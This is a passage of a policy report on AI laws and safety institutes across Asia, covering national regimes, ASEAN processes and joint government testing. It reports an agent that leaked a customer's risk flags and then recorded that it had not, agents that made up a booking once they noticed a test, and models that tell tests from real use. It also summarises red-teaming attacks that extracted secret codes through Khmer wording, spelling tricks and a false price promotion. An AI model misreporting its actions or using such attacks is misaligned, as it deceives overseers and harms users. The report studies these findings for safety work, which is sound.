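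The law also addresses the redress problem that critics raised in Seoul. If a high-risk system causes harm even though everybody followed the rules, the organisation that deployed it must compensate the victim and can then try to recover the money from the provider. This is good for victims but may be hard on a provincial hospital that bought a foreign system under a contract it had no power to negotiate.

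The law leaves the size of fines to government decrees. Systems already running in March 2026 have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in health care, education and finance. So, as in South Korea, there is almost no evidence from 2026 of how the law works when applied to established companies.

### Japan and Taiwan

Japan's AI promotion law, in full effect since September 2025, places most of its duties on the government. The prime minister chairs a headquarters that writes a national AI plan. Companies must try to cooperate with government policy, but face no fine if they don't. If AI violates people's rights, officials can investigate and give guidance or advice.

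On paper, this is weaker than South Korea's Act, but Japanese companies often follow official guidance without the threat of a fine, partly because they will need the same ministry's goodwill later. A foreign company with few staff in Japan has less reason to do so. Japan also has guidelines for businesses that develop or use AI. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) interprets them as placing much of the practical responsibility on the businesses that use AI.

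Taiwan's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, mainly instructs ministries. It sets out seven principles, including privacy, transparency and accountability. The digital ministry must develop a system for classifying risk, and other ministries must review the laws in their own fields. The Act itself sets no fines for companies. Its practical effect will depend on the rules that follow from this work, so the financial regulator's rules will probably matter more to a bank in Taipei than the Act does.

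### China

China has no single AI law. It has separate rules for particular technologies, several of which The News International's *South Korea passes world’s first comprehensive AI law, reshaping global regulation* calls "vertical laws". These rules have covered recommendation algorithms since 2022, "deep synthesis" (which includes deepfakes) since January 2023, and generative AI since August 2023. Laws on cybersecurity and personal data also apply.

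The generative AI rules cover services for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the public there. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which officials take to include most general chatbots, the provider must pass a security assessment and register before launch. A technical standard published in 2024 shows what this involves:

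1. The provider checks samples of its training data for illegal or harmful material.
2. It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering risks such as subversion, discrimination and violations of privacy.
3. It draws at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.
4. It tests refusals in both directions. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

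The last step prevents a developer from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the registration system and can order a provider to correct or suspend a service. Violations can also lead to penalties under other laws. For serious breaches of personal data law, fines can reach 50 million yuan (about US$7 million) or 5% of annual revenue. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the regulator can have it blocked.

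Since September 2025, China has required AI providers to put visible labels on AI-generated text, sound, images and video, and to hide a second label in the file's data. Social media platforms must look for the hidden label and warn users when they find one or suspect that content is AI-generated. South Korea's labelling duty applies only to AI providers. China's approach is more likely to catch an unlabelled video from a foreign tool, but it also gives platforms another reason to examine everything people post.

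Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, also from September 2025, is guidance without penalties. It covers dangers that the registration tests largely leave out, including the loss of human control over advanced AI, and proposes grading risks by how capable a system is, where people use it and how widely. China's binding rules are therefore strongest on content, and it discusses catastrophic risk mostly in a voluntary document.

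### Singapore and India

Singapore published a framework for AI agents in January 2026. An agent can send a payment or delete a file, so a mistake may do damage before anyone reads the output. The framework recommends that organisations limit in advance what an agent can do and which data it can access, name the people responsible for it, test and monitor it, and train its users. For example, a travel company could let an agent search for flights but require a person to approve any purchase above S$500.

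Responsibility stays with the organisation that deploys the agent, even if another company built the model. Wang approves of this, arguing that whoever bears the consequences of an action should have the final say over it. Wang also promotes a system for recording and approving agents' actions, and so has a stake in the argument. The arrangement works well for a bank that can write its own limits into the software, but less well for a small shop using a ready-made agent whose settings it barely understands.

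*Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes a "human oversight paradox", in which rules require human control of systems meant to work without it. If a clerk has to approve 400 actions a day, the company has probably lost both the time it hoped to save and most of the protection that human approval was meant to provide.

India's AI governance guidelines, published in November 2025, set out seven principles and conclude that the country doesn't need a separate AI law for now. They rely on existing laws on information technology, data and consumer protection, along with voluntary commitments and a planned database of AI incidents. But India has made binding rules where it saw an urgent problem. Since February 2026, platforms have had to label synthetic media and to remove unlawful content within three hours of an official or court order. This deadline leaves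 very little time to question an order, which makes the removal rule one of the harsher binding rules in the region. A platform that breaks either rule risks losing its legal protection against being sued over what users post.

### Drafts in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and the Philippines

None of these four countries had a general AI law in early 2026. Malaysia was the closest to having one, as its digital minister planned to bring an AI governance bill to parliament around mid-year. Thailand had consulted the public in 2025 on draft principles that would let sector regulators decide which uses to ban or treat as high-risk. The principles would also have required foreign providers of high-risk AI to have a Thai representative.

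Indonesia was preparing two presidential regulations, one with a national AI roadmap and one on ethics. A president can issue these quickly because they don't need a vote in parliament, but they can't create criminal penalties. In the Philippines, members of Congress had proposed many AI bills, including one for a national AI commission, but had passed none of the general ones. Any of these positions may have changed later in 2026. Malaysian and Thai ministers can draw on ASEAN's voluntary guide, which gives all four governments some shared vocabulary for any laws they adopt.

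### Australia's planned standards

Australia dropped plans for a general AI law in 2025, then partly changed course. On 15 July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised national AI standards, with legislation due in parliament in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI, data centre laws in policy pivot*. Until then the country has a voluntary safety standard and non-binding official guidance, as Mondaq's *Five Decisions That Will Define Australia’s AI Future* explains. Existing consumer, privacy and other laws still apply.

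Most of the published detail concerns data centres. According to Mondaq's *Australia's AI Infrastructure Consultation*, the proposal would exempt sites with a grid connection below 30 megawatts, set basic requirements for those between 30 and 100, and apply the toughest requirements to sites above 100 or to owners whose sites total 150. Owners of large sites would have to bring enough new renewable generation into the grid to offset all the electricity they use. The government presents this as a matter of both sovereignty and electricity bills. *Getting it right* (PM&C, 2026), the consultation paper from the prime minister's department, says "sovereign AI capability" relies on secure data centres in Australia.

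The frontier AI part is less substantial. Laboratories permitted to do large-scale training in Australia might have to meet minimum security and safety standards and report certain incidents to the authorities. The government would then learn about a dangerous training run in Australia, but the rules would not cover models trained overseas, which is where Australians get nearly all of their frontier AI. The government also wants to attract such training, and developers that dislike the conditions can go elsewhere. Albanese has said he won't try to legislate "for every possible eventuality or risk", in case Australia misses out on the investment altogether, as quoted in International Business Times Australia's *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards*.

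### A medical chatbot in four countries

Suppose an American company with annual revenue of US$1 billion and no office in Asia launches a chatbot that asks people about their symptoms, suggests what might be wrong and advises them what to do. The chatbot runs on another developer's model.

In **Seoul**, the company must tell users that they are talking to AI and label the answers. It can do both on the chat screen. It must also decide whether the chatbot is high-impact. The statute covers health services and digital medical devices, and Korea JoongAng Daily gives medical advice as an example, but the ministry said in January that no Korean service qualified. Since patients use this chatbot without a doctor's involvement, the company would be wise to ask for a ruling and prepare for the chatbot to be classed as high-impact. The company's revenue is above 1 trillion won, so it needs a Korean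 representative. If the chatbot counts as a medical device, it also needs clearance from the drug safety ministry, and the drafters of the AI decree intended compliance with medical-device law to satisfy the overlapping AI duties. Any frontier duties would fall on the developer of the underlying model.

In **Hanoi**, the company would probably have to classify the chatbot as high-risk, because a wrong answer could damage someone's health. It would then have to notify the ministry, complete the conformity assessment and name a contact in Vietnam before launch. The chatbot gets no transition period because it is a new service. The company must also file an assessment of the risks of sending Vietnamese users' personal data abroad. Fines for serious violations of the transfer rules can reach 5% of the previous year's revenue, which is US$50 million for this company.

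Japan's AI law requires companies only to try to cooperate with government policy. But software that diagnoses disease may need approval as a medical device, and a foreign manufacturer must work through a licensed company in Japan. Only doctors may practise medicine, so a health chatbot must not present its answers as a doctor's diagnosis. Privacy law generally requires consent before a company collects medical histories.

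In **Singapore**, the voluntary framework for agents becomes relevant if the chatbot can book appointments or order medicine. The Health Sciences Authority regulates software intended for diagnosis or treatment as a medical device, and a company registered in Singapore must submit the application. Singapore's data protection law also applies.

So the company has a lot to do to comply with the law in all four cities, and in Tokyo and Singapore nearly all of that work comes from medical and privacy law. Medical-device rules depend on what a product is intended to do, so if the company sells it as a general assistant that happens to answer medical questions, it may avoid most of them while giving patients exactly the same advice. South Korea and Vietnam would still require it to be open about the use of AI. For a product with no specialist regulator, such as an AI companion for lonely people,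 the requirements in South Korea and Vietnam would differ much more from those in Japan and Singapore.

### Which rules reach frontier risks

Most of these regimes attach duties to uses of AI, such as making loan decisions, diagnosing patients or producing fake videos. Only a few deal with what a powerful model might do before anyone has put it to a particular use.

| Country | What mainly triggers a duty | Duties specific to frontier models | Penalty under the AI rules themselves |
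|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Generative AI, high-impact uses, training computing | Yes, above 10²⁶ FLOPs and two other conditions | Up to 30 million won |
| Vietnam | The provider's risk classification | Little, since risk depends mainly on use | Set by decree |
| Japan | Mostly duties on government | No | None |
| Taiwan | Duties on ministries | No | None |
| China | Public services that can influence opinion | Mostly voluntary, through Framework 2.0 | Correction or suspension, plus fines under other laws |
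| Singapore | None under the framework for agents | No | None |
| India | None under the guidelines | No | None |
| Australia (planned) | Data-centre size, large-scale training | Yes, for training in Australia | Not settled |

Of the general laws, only South Korea's has a binding threshold for frontier models, and in January the country's own ministry thought nobody had crossed it. The threshold counts only the computation used in training, so it can miss models that developers later make much more capable by giving them tools or letting them reason for longer. The proposed Korean power to designate dangerous models individually would handle these cases better, provided the ministry has people who can identify them.

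Countries outside the region are often weak on frontier risk too. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses, or for controlling how companies deploy risky systems. The assessment uses only public documents, so it could miss a confidential arrangement between a government and a developer.

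Use-based rules still reduce some frontier risks. A limit on what an agent can do in a power station helps whether the agent fails because of a bug or because it is pursuing a goal of its own. But a hospital in Busan can't find out before release that its supplier's next model is good at designing pathogens.

### Binding or voluntary

The usual argument for voluntary rules is that governments can introduce and change them faster than laws. South Korea's first general AI bill dates from 2021, but the Act took effect only in 2026, and the ministry began rewriting the guidelines on high-impact AI within a year of that. Singapore can replace a framework without going to parliament. Speed is a good reason to keep technical advice voluntary, because it goes out of date quickly. It is a weaker reason for basic duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine or reporting a death,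 because these are unlikely to become obsolete.

Regulators are also scarce. Even South Korea's ministry, which has far more specialists than its counterpart in Laos, has struggled to explain which AI is high-impact. A poorer country that copied the Korean Act would probably lack the staff to answer questions sent to its help desk. Vietnam lets companies classify their own AI systems, which reduces regulators' initial work, but they still have to catch companies that understate the risks.

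The evidence on investment comes mostly from companies that would have to obey the rules. In *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, 심 reports that Frederico Costa of Amazon Web Services praised South Korea for spending the first year on guidance. Costa cited research in which European companies unsure of their legal duties tended to cut planned AI investment by about 20%. This supports clear rules more than voluntary ones, since a vague guideline can leave a company just as unsure. The News International quotes Lim Jung-wook of Startup Alliance on a simpler complaint among Korean startups: "Why do we have to be the first to do this?"

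The companies most likely to cause harm can ignore voluntary rules. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that aspiration and voluntary standards "aren't doing a lot". South Korea published national AI ethics principles in August 2026, with three core values and seven guidelines, and experts immediately objected that they had no legal force and no specific standards (Lee, 2026, *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*).

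Korean privacy law provides the best evidence of enforcement from 2026. Mondaq's *Amendments To Korea’s Personal Information Protection Act* reports that in June the privacy regulator fined Coupang, an online retailer, 624.68 billion won (roughly US$450 million) over a leak affecting about 37.55 million people. That is more than 20,000 times the AI Act's maximum fine. In July the regulator fined TikTok 10.31 billion won and Apple 252 million won, so it does pursue foreign companies. Since September it has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their total revenue for repeated or very serious violations.

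The comparison suggests that whether a law is binding matters less than the size of the penalty and the strength of the regulator. These fines do not prove that a strict AI law would work, because a leak is fairly easy to establish, while it is much harder to show that a company managed a model's risks badly. The AI Basic Act currently gives Google very little reason to fear a fine, though Google may still comply to protect its reputation or to avoid an order to change its product.

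Blocking a service puts more pressure on a foreign company than a small fine does. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines had no general AI law when they blocked Grok over sexualised images, but a guideline would not have given them the power to do so. Japan asked for improvements without blocking it. xAI restricted the feature, but governments elsewhere were also pressing the company, so it is impossible to say how much the bans contributed.

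A government's power to block an AI service shrinks as the country comes to depend on it. Blocking Grok caused little disruption in Indonesia because people had other chatbots. If the same model ran hospital records and tax offices, the minister would hesitate to block it, and the company would know that. A spare supplier or fallback model therefore makes a law easier to enforce. This is a better argument for some sovereign capacity than most arguments based on national pride.

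A government with few specialists should probably keep detailed technical advice voluntary and make a handful of simple duties binding. The law could require foreign providers above a certain size to name a local contact and report serious incidents within days. It could also let the government suspend a dangerous service, with a right of appeal so that ministers can't use this power to silence critics. Existing medical, financial and privacy regulators can handle much of the rest. These rules would give Laos or the Philippines a practical way to respond to a harmful chatbot, but they still wouldn't know whether the next frontier model is safe to release.

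## Government safety institutes and joint testing

Several governments in the region have set up AI safety institutes, which test models but generally don't regulate them. An institute can show that a chatbot gives dangerous answers in Malay, but the power to fine the company or block the service, if it exists, usually belongs to a ministry or regulator.

### The institutes and who can act on their findings

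Singapore's university-based institute has led much of the region's joint testing. It works with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency that promotes the digital economy and also regulates it. Other countries divide the work differently:

| Country | Who tests | Part in recent joint tests | Who can act against a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute, with IMDA | Led a ten-language test and co-led a test of AI agents | IMDA and other regulators |
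| South Korea | Korea AI Safety Institute | Judged answers in Korean; tested agents with Singapore | Science ministry and privacy regulator |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Judged answers in Japanese and repeated the Japanese test | Ministries, mainly through advice |
| Australia | A government-mandated team | Repeated the Mandarin test | Consumer, privacy and other regulators |
| India | An institute announced in January 2025 | None in the ten-language test, though it included Telugu | Officials and courts, for online content |
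| China | Several bodies, including the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | None in the ten-language test | Cyberspace Administration of China |

Governments generally test AI systems without controlling their release. China is the main exception because its internet regulator can keep an unregistered chatbot off the Chinese market. That power is separate from the work of the Beijing institute. Zeng Yi of the institute co-led the 24-country assessment for the World Internet Conference. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that most of those countries had made more progress on setting up institutions than on technical evaluation or checking whether companies comply.

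The ten-language test and the Singapore–South Korea test of agents both used models that were already available for download or online, so they provide no evidence that any Asian institute sees models before release. Singapore's agreement with Anthropic may bring such access, but Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become less reliable because models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

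### How a multilingual safety test works

Singapore ran the ten-language test for the group now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The languages included Cantonese, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the method.

The testers first chose five harms to look for: privacy violations, violent crime, non-violent crime, breaches of intellectual property and jailbreaks. Using the same list for every language makes the results comparable but can miss local problems. For an earlier exercise on cultural bias, organisers instead held workshops to identify the three main concerns in each of nine countries, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*.

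The team took 699 prompts from existing English test sets, including 251 jailbreak attempts. Some prompts were harmless, which helps to detect a model that refuses everything. People and translation software translated the prompts into the other nine languages, and native speakers checked the results. With literal translation, an English name in a Korean sentence makes the prompt a mixture of languages, and a question about a Japanese media figure may mean little to a Malay speaker. Adapting each prompt to the local culture would fix this, but the test would then no longer be quite the same in every language.

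Singapore put the prompts to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged the answers, and people with knowledge of each language judged them again. They decided whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant, and whether it was a refusal. Where the human and the machine disagreed, the human's verdict counted. The main scores are simple:

- **Acceptability rate** = acceptable answers ÷ all answers
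- **Refusal rate** = refusals ÷ all answers
- **Discrepancy rate** = answers on which human and machine disagree ÷ answers that both judged

Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, even in Mandarin and Japanese, but every language was within about 10–15% of the English results. Protection was weakest against jailbreaks and strongest for intellectual property. The scores do not show that models responding in Malay, Cantonese, Mandarin and Telugu sometimes gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions. Japanese and Korean refusals tended to avoid a blunt "no", which makes them harder to count.

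Small differences between languages may be chance. If a model gives acceptable answers to a share p of n prompts, the margin of error is roughly:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If 85 of 100 answers about violent crime are acceptable, the margin of error is 7 percentage points either way, so a five-point gap between English and Malay in that category would be weak evidence of a real difference. Over all 699 prompts, the margin falls below 3 points. These margins cover only sampling error. Most languages also had few human judges, and the reported results come from a single run.

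The test dates from early 2025 and both models are now old, so the scores are less useful now than the method. Other governments can reuse the test sets, which the team published through Moonshot, an open-source testing toolkit.

### The red-teaming challenges

IMDA has also run two events at which people from across Asia tried to make AI systems fail. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* describes the first, held in late 2024, which tested four models for cultural stereotypes, including SEA-LION and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. Nearly 70% of the biased answers were in regional languages, and 86.1% of them took only one prompt, according to Campaign Asia's *Nearly 70% of bias incidents in AI LLMs occur in regional languages*. The 70% figure is a share of the failures people found, so it partly depends on how often they tried each language. *Ask What Your Country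 Can Do For You* (2025) makes a good case that the exercise was useful for another reason: it gave Singapore material for building new tests.

The second challenge, in January 2026, dealt with data leakage. More than 80 people with backgrounds in AI, cybersecurity, linguistics and sociology came to Singapore from 14 countries, including Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar, China, India and Japan. Each had three hours to try to extract secret codes from seven simulated applications, such as a vending machine and a coding assistant, built in English and then translated into a regional language. The applications ran on Google's Gemma 3 or on a SEA-LION model based on it.

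IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) sorts the attacks into four types and gives the share of attempts that succeeded:

| Type of attack | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the intent in wording the system doesn't recognise | 48.15% | 58.90% |
| Changing spelling, characters or encoding | 21.59% | 52.54% |
| Using politeness, authority or local custom | 37.56% | 26.26% |
| Disguising the request as a technical or other task | 46.28% | 47.25% |

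IMDA concludes that regional-language applications were more vulnerable to most attacks. The averages support this, but the difference for the last attack type is only one point, and social and cultural attacks worked better in English. The large gap is in spelling and encoding attacks. This is consistent with a tokeniser breaking unfamiliar text into fragments, though the challenge didn't isolate the cause.

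The comparison has other weaknesses. Organisers assigned each country to one of the two models, so differences between countries may partly reflect the model. Players also faced the same seven puzzles in both languages, so solving a puzzle in one language could help them solve it in the other. The two models were related and fairly small, so the results provide little evidence of how well the best closed models protect secrets in Khmer.

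The individual attacks are more convincing evidence than the averages. A Cambodian player asked an application in Khmer to teach the word that solved the level, and it revealed the password. A player on Singapore's team got further with colloquial Malay than with formal Malay, while a Japanese player succeeded with wording that resembled an official instruction. Someone writing in English falsely told the vending machine that a promotion had cut all prices by 90%, and it sold a drink at the reduced price.

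The same Khmer question also produced a leak in one attempt but not in another. One player needed 58 attempts in English to get a leak that took one attempt in Khmer. If each attempt has an independent chance p of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An application that resists 95% of attempts therefore has about a 95% chance of leaking at least once in 58 attempts. IMDA advises developers to repeat each test, check outputs before users see them and test every language separately.

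### Whether AI agents leak data in ordinary work

An agent can leak information while carrying out a user's request, as well as when it is attacked. The Singaporean and South Korean institutes jointly tested for this. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), written by four researchers from each institute, reports the results.

The institutes designed 12 routine tasks, six each. In one, an agent prepared a new employee's handover from files that also contained passwords and health information. Others involved booking flights, handling refunds and turning internal records into a public help page. The tasks covered five ways of mishandling data:

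- failing to recognise that information is sensitive;
- giving it to the wrong audience;
- breaking an explicit company policy;
- collecting or sharing more than the task needs;
- using systems or records outside the task.

Each institute built its own test environment and ran every task ten times with each of three large models, for a total of 720 runs. Two of the models, which the report calls A and B, were closed, and the third, C, was open-weight. A fourth model, D, played the human user and judged the results against 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria per task. Some criteria measured whether the agent did the job correctly, and others measured whether it handled the data safely. If an agent never sent an email, the judge marked the criteria about leaks in that email as not applicable, so that an incompetent agent wouldn't look safe.

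Combining the two groups of tasks gives these results for runs that met every applicable criterion:

| Model and institute | Fully correct | Fully safe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, Singapore | 54% | 49% | 19% |
| A, South Korea | 56% | 49% | 18% |
| B, Singapore | 66% | 81% | 48% |
| B, South Korea | 51% | 77% | 33% |
| C, Singapore | 57% | 46% | 21% |
| C, South Korea | 47% | 43% | 23% |

The figures in the "both" column are very low partly because an agent must meet every criterion to pass. An agent that meets each of ten independent criteria 90% of the time will meet all ten only 35% of the time. Across the institutes' two sets of tasks, the models met between 74% and 94% of the individual correctness criteria and between 80% and 100% of the safety criteria, though a single failure can be serious when the data is a password.

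Agents often completed tasks competently but not safely. In one task, a pushy customer asked about a delayed laptop and demanded the supplier's identity and prices. In Singapore's runs, models A and C handled the order correctly every time, but neither had a fully safe run. In another task, an agent identified a customer's internal risk flags as information it must not reveal, revealed them, and then recorded that it hadn't, so a company relying on that record would have missed the leak.

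The two environments gave different scores even though the institutes had agreed on the tasks and criteria. Model B completed 48% of Singapore's runs correctly and safely but 33% of South Korea's. Both institutes found B the safest, so the safety ranking is more trustworthy than any exact score. A law that required an agent to score 90% on a test would also have to specify the software, simulated user and scoring rules, or companies could choose an easier version.

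Some failures came from the test itself. The simulated user sometimes invented booking details or began acting as the assistant, which happened in about 5% of Singapore's runs. In the flight-booking task, a few agents noticed that they were in a test and made up a reservation. Human reviewers checked a tenth of the runs and agreed with the machine judge on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's sample and 95.6% in South Korea's. This agreement is evidence that the scoring was reliable, but weaker evidence that the tasks resemble real office work.

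The report doesn't name the models. This may make developers more willing to cooperate, but a hospital choosing an agent can't use the results to avoid A or C.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore has also tried to get scientists to agree on priorities for safety research. On 26 April 2025, it brought together more than 100 people from universities, companies and governments, according to Singapore AISI's *Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI)*. The resulting Singapore Consensus divided technical research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release.

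A second meeting followed on 18 and 19 May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes how its writers began with research proposals from the International AI Safety Report and other sources, sent a draft to a 14-member steering committee and all participants, and revised it over several rounds. The committee included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Xue Lan and Andrew Yao from China. Contributors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, and from the Japanese, South Korean and British institutes.

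They contributed as individuals, so the text does not commit any company or government. It also reflects a consensus among people Singapore invited, and the contributor list includes no government body or university from any other Southeast Asian country. Contributors from Jakarta or Hanoi might have given scams or language coverage higher priority.

The 2026 text adds a fourth area, society's ability to withstand failures and misuse. Its priorities include open-weight models, which the text puts 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and AI systems that can undermine human oversight. It also calls for safety tests in many languages. Casper and Mindermann point out that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so better research won't help much if developers have no reason to use it.

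A companion report deals with AI agents. It sets out ten principles, covering three stages of an agent's life:

- **Design:** Give the agent only the access its task needs (least privilege), make clear which agent acted and for whom (traceable identity), and keep records that nobody can quietly alter (auditability).
- **Testing and launch:** Test the agent and release it in stages (validated deployment), prepare for attacks (adversarial resilience), and check what happens when agents interact (multi-agent stability).
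- **Operation:** Watch for drift from permitted behaviour (runtime assurance), keep a way to stop or reverse actions (interruptibility), make decisions understandable (legibility), and put people at the points where their judgement matters (human oversight).

Least privilege would have been the most direct way to prevent the refund leak. If the agent that talked to the customer had received only the instruction "send to a supervisor", without the risk flags, it would have had nothing to reveal. Human approval is less dependable when requests are frequent, so the companion report suggests reserving it for risky or irreversible actions and giving agents more freedom only as they prove reliable.

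The principles are more mature for access controls, which ordinary computer security already uses, than for groups of agents. The companion report leaves out agents that work as engineered but pursue the wrong goals, the case that people worried about loss of control fear most.

### What testing gives a country without frontier developers

A country can get useful evidence from testing without building a frontier model. For example, it can learn that a chatbot protects passwords in English but reveals them in Khmer, then refuse to buy it or demand a fix. Testing also trains people who can tell whether a supplier's safety claims make sense. It takes fairly little staff time. Putting the network's 699 prompts to two models produces about 1,400 answers, which one person could judge in around 47 hours at two minutes each. Translating the prompts into Khmer or Lao would take much longer, but the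 country would only have to do it once.

A country gains less from joining another country's test than from running its own. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish between deciding what to test and controlling the computers, money and model access needed to test it. They studied 12 African projects and the network's three published joint exercises. In the joint exercises, the institutes that led the work also ran the models. Kenya's researchers moved from judging answers to designing fraud tasks, but no published record shows them running a model. The study relies on public documents, so it could have missed unpublished work.

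Cambodia was in a similar position at the 2026 challenge. Its players found some of the most striking failures, and its partner institute checked the Khmer translations. But IMDA and its contractor, Terra Systems, designed the challenge and analysed the results. Cambodia could change this by running its own Khmer test on an open-weight model and publishing the results. Singapore could help by handing over the software and letting Cambodian researchers choose the next set of harms to test for.

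Even Singapore depends on developers when it tests closed models. A company can limit what testers see, and ordinary paid access doesn't let them inspect a model's internals. Adan and colleagues also warn that evaluators who rely on a company's resources may avoid findings that could make them lose access. An institute can reduce this risk by writing a right to publish into any agreement and by testing models from several companies.

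Testing probably also helps a small country in negotiations. Singapore got American and Chinese developers to work on the same research agenda, and officials from ASEAN's working group on AI governance observed the 2026 challenge. Singapore's later proposals on incident reporting and international safeguards carry more weight because it has done this work. Its money and diplomatic skill also matter, so it is hard to say how much influence Laos would gain by opening an institute.

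None of this gives an institute much power over a release. If Singapore's testers found a dangerous flaw in an American model a week before launch, they could warn the company, other governments and the public. Singapore might restrict the service at home, but it couldn't stop the launch in California. With an open-weight model it would have even less control, since people could download the model abroad and remove its safeguards. Testers therefore need to find dangerous flaws early and have an agreed way to reach someone who can delay the release.

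## How ASEAN makes AI policy

A country that can't afford its own testing institute, or that has too little influence for a Californian developer to heed it, could in principle work with its neighbours. In Southeast Asia that mostly means going through ASEAN, which has no power to regulate AI. Its members write texts together, and each government then decides what to do with them.

### The procedure

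ASEAN's charter bases decisions on "consultation and consensus", so nobody votes. A text passes when no member objects, which means that any of the eleven governments can block it or, more often, get a sentence softened. AI policy usually goes through these steps:

1. A member government offers to lead on a topic and does much of the preparatory work.
2. The Working Group on AI Governance, made up of national officials, develops the text.
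3. The ASEAN Digital Senior Officials' Meeting reviews it.
4. The digital ministers adopt it at their annual meeting. The most prominent texts go on to a leaders' summit.
5. Each government carries out as much of it as it wants to.

This is only the digital ministers' route. Trade agreements go through the economic ministers, some shared computing projects through the science ministers, and much of the work on scams through the ministers responsible for transnational crime. ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026) puts the working group in charge of aligning members' AI policies and safety efforts, with support from ASEAN AI SAFE, but neither body has authority over the other ministers.

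### The 2024 guide and its expansion

The digital ministers agreed in February 2023 to produce a guide to AI, and Singapore led the work. Technology companies including Meta, Google and IBM commented on a draft that year. The ministers adopted the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024. The working group played no part because it didn't exist yet. The guide recommended setting it up, according to Woo and Yeoh in *The Balancing Act*.

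The guide is for organisations that develop or use AI. It has seven principles: transparency and explainability, fairness and equity, security and safety, robustness and reliability, human-centricity, privacy and data governance, and accountability and integrity. Its most practical advice is about how closely people should supervise a system. For example, a shop can let software recommend shoes without supervision, but in a hospital a doctor should make the final diagnosis. Much of this comes from Singapore's framework.

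In January 2025 the ministers approved an expanded guide on generative AI, which covers risks such as deepfakes, false answers and leaks of confidential information. They also approved a Responsible AI Roadmap for 2025 to 2030. ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, described the original guide as a "baseline standard" (Kao (2025), in *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*), but no member has to meet it.

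Members have since done very different things:

- **Brunei** published its own guide in 2025, with principles much like ASEAN's.
- **Malaysia** issued national guidelines, also with seven principles.
- **Thailand** runs an AI Governance Clinic, which helps organisations apply its national guidelines.
- **Indonesia** has used ministerial circulars, and its financial regulator has written AI guidelines for banks.
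- **Singapore** has revised its own framework three times.
- **Vietnam** passed a binding law. Its deputy science minister, Hoang Minh, still called the ASEAN guides useful references in September 2026, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam seeks to build safe AI future with China, ASEAN* (2026).
- **Cambodia and Laos** are drafting national strategies after completing readiness assessments designed by UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency.

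The ASEAN guide doesn't account for all of this. Singapore's framework (2019) and Indonesia's first circular on AI ethics (December 2023) came before it, and UNESCO seems to have influenced Cambodia and Laos more directly. Brunei is the guide's clearest success, because a small administration without a national AI strategy published its own guide the year after ASEAN's. Even without the ASEAN guide, though, Brunei might have borrowed from Singapore.

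### ASEAN AI SAFE

Malaysia proposed the safety network and made it a priority as ASEAN chair in 2025. ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the project that January. A Malaysian government centre then studied its feasibility and consulted the other members, as MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025) describes. ASEAN's leaders adopted the declaration in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. It is hard to establish how far civil-society groups influenced the declaration.

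The ASEAN AI Safety Network is voluntary and non-binding. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* (2025) lists its main tasks as sharing knowledge, coordinating research, bringing disciplines together and helping members develop safeguards. The network is also meant to work with companies, universities and civil society. None of these tasks requires it to test models, and developers do not have to answer its questions.

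Under the declaration, ministers were to settle how the network would operate and who would fund it, and Malaysia was to submit a formal proposal. In January 2026 Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, as The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026) reports. The announcement did not publicly settle the funding.

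Progress since then has been slow. In July, Woo and Yeoh, who work at the Malaysian centre that led the project, wrote that Malaysia was still setting up the secretariat. Later that month Kao (2026), in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, promised that the network would be "formally established within this year". By early December there was no clear sign that this had happened, though it still could before the end of the year. Neither ASEAN nor Malaysia appears to have published a budget, a staff list or any work by the network.

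Such delays are not unusual for ASEAN. It launched a regional computer emergency response team (CERT) in October 2024, and in May 2026 its leaders were still welcoming "progress in operationalising" it.

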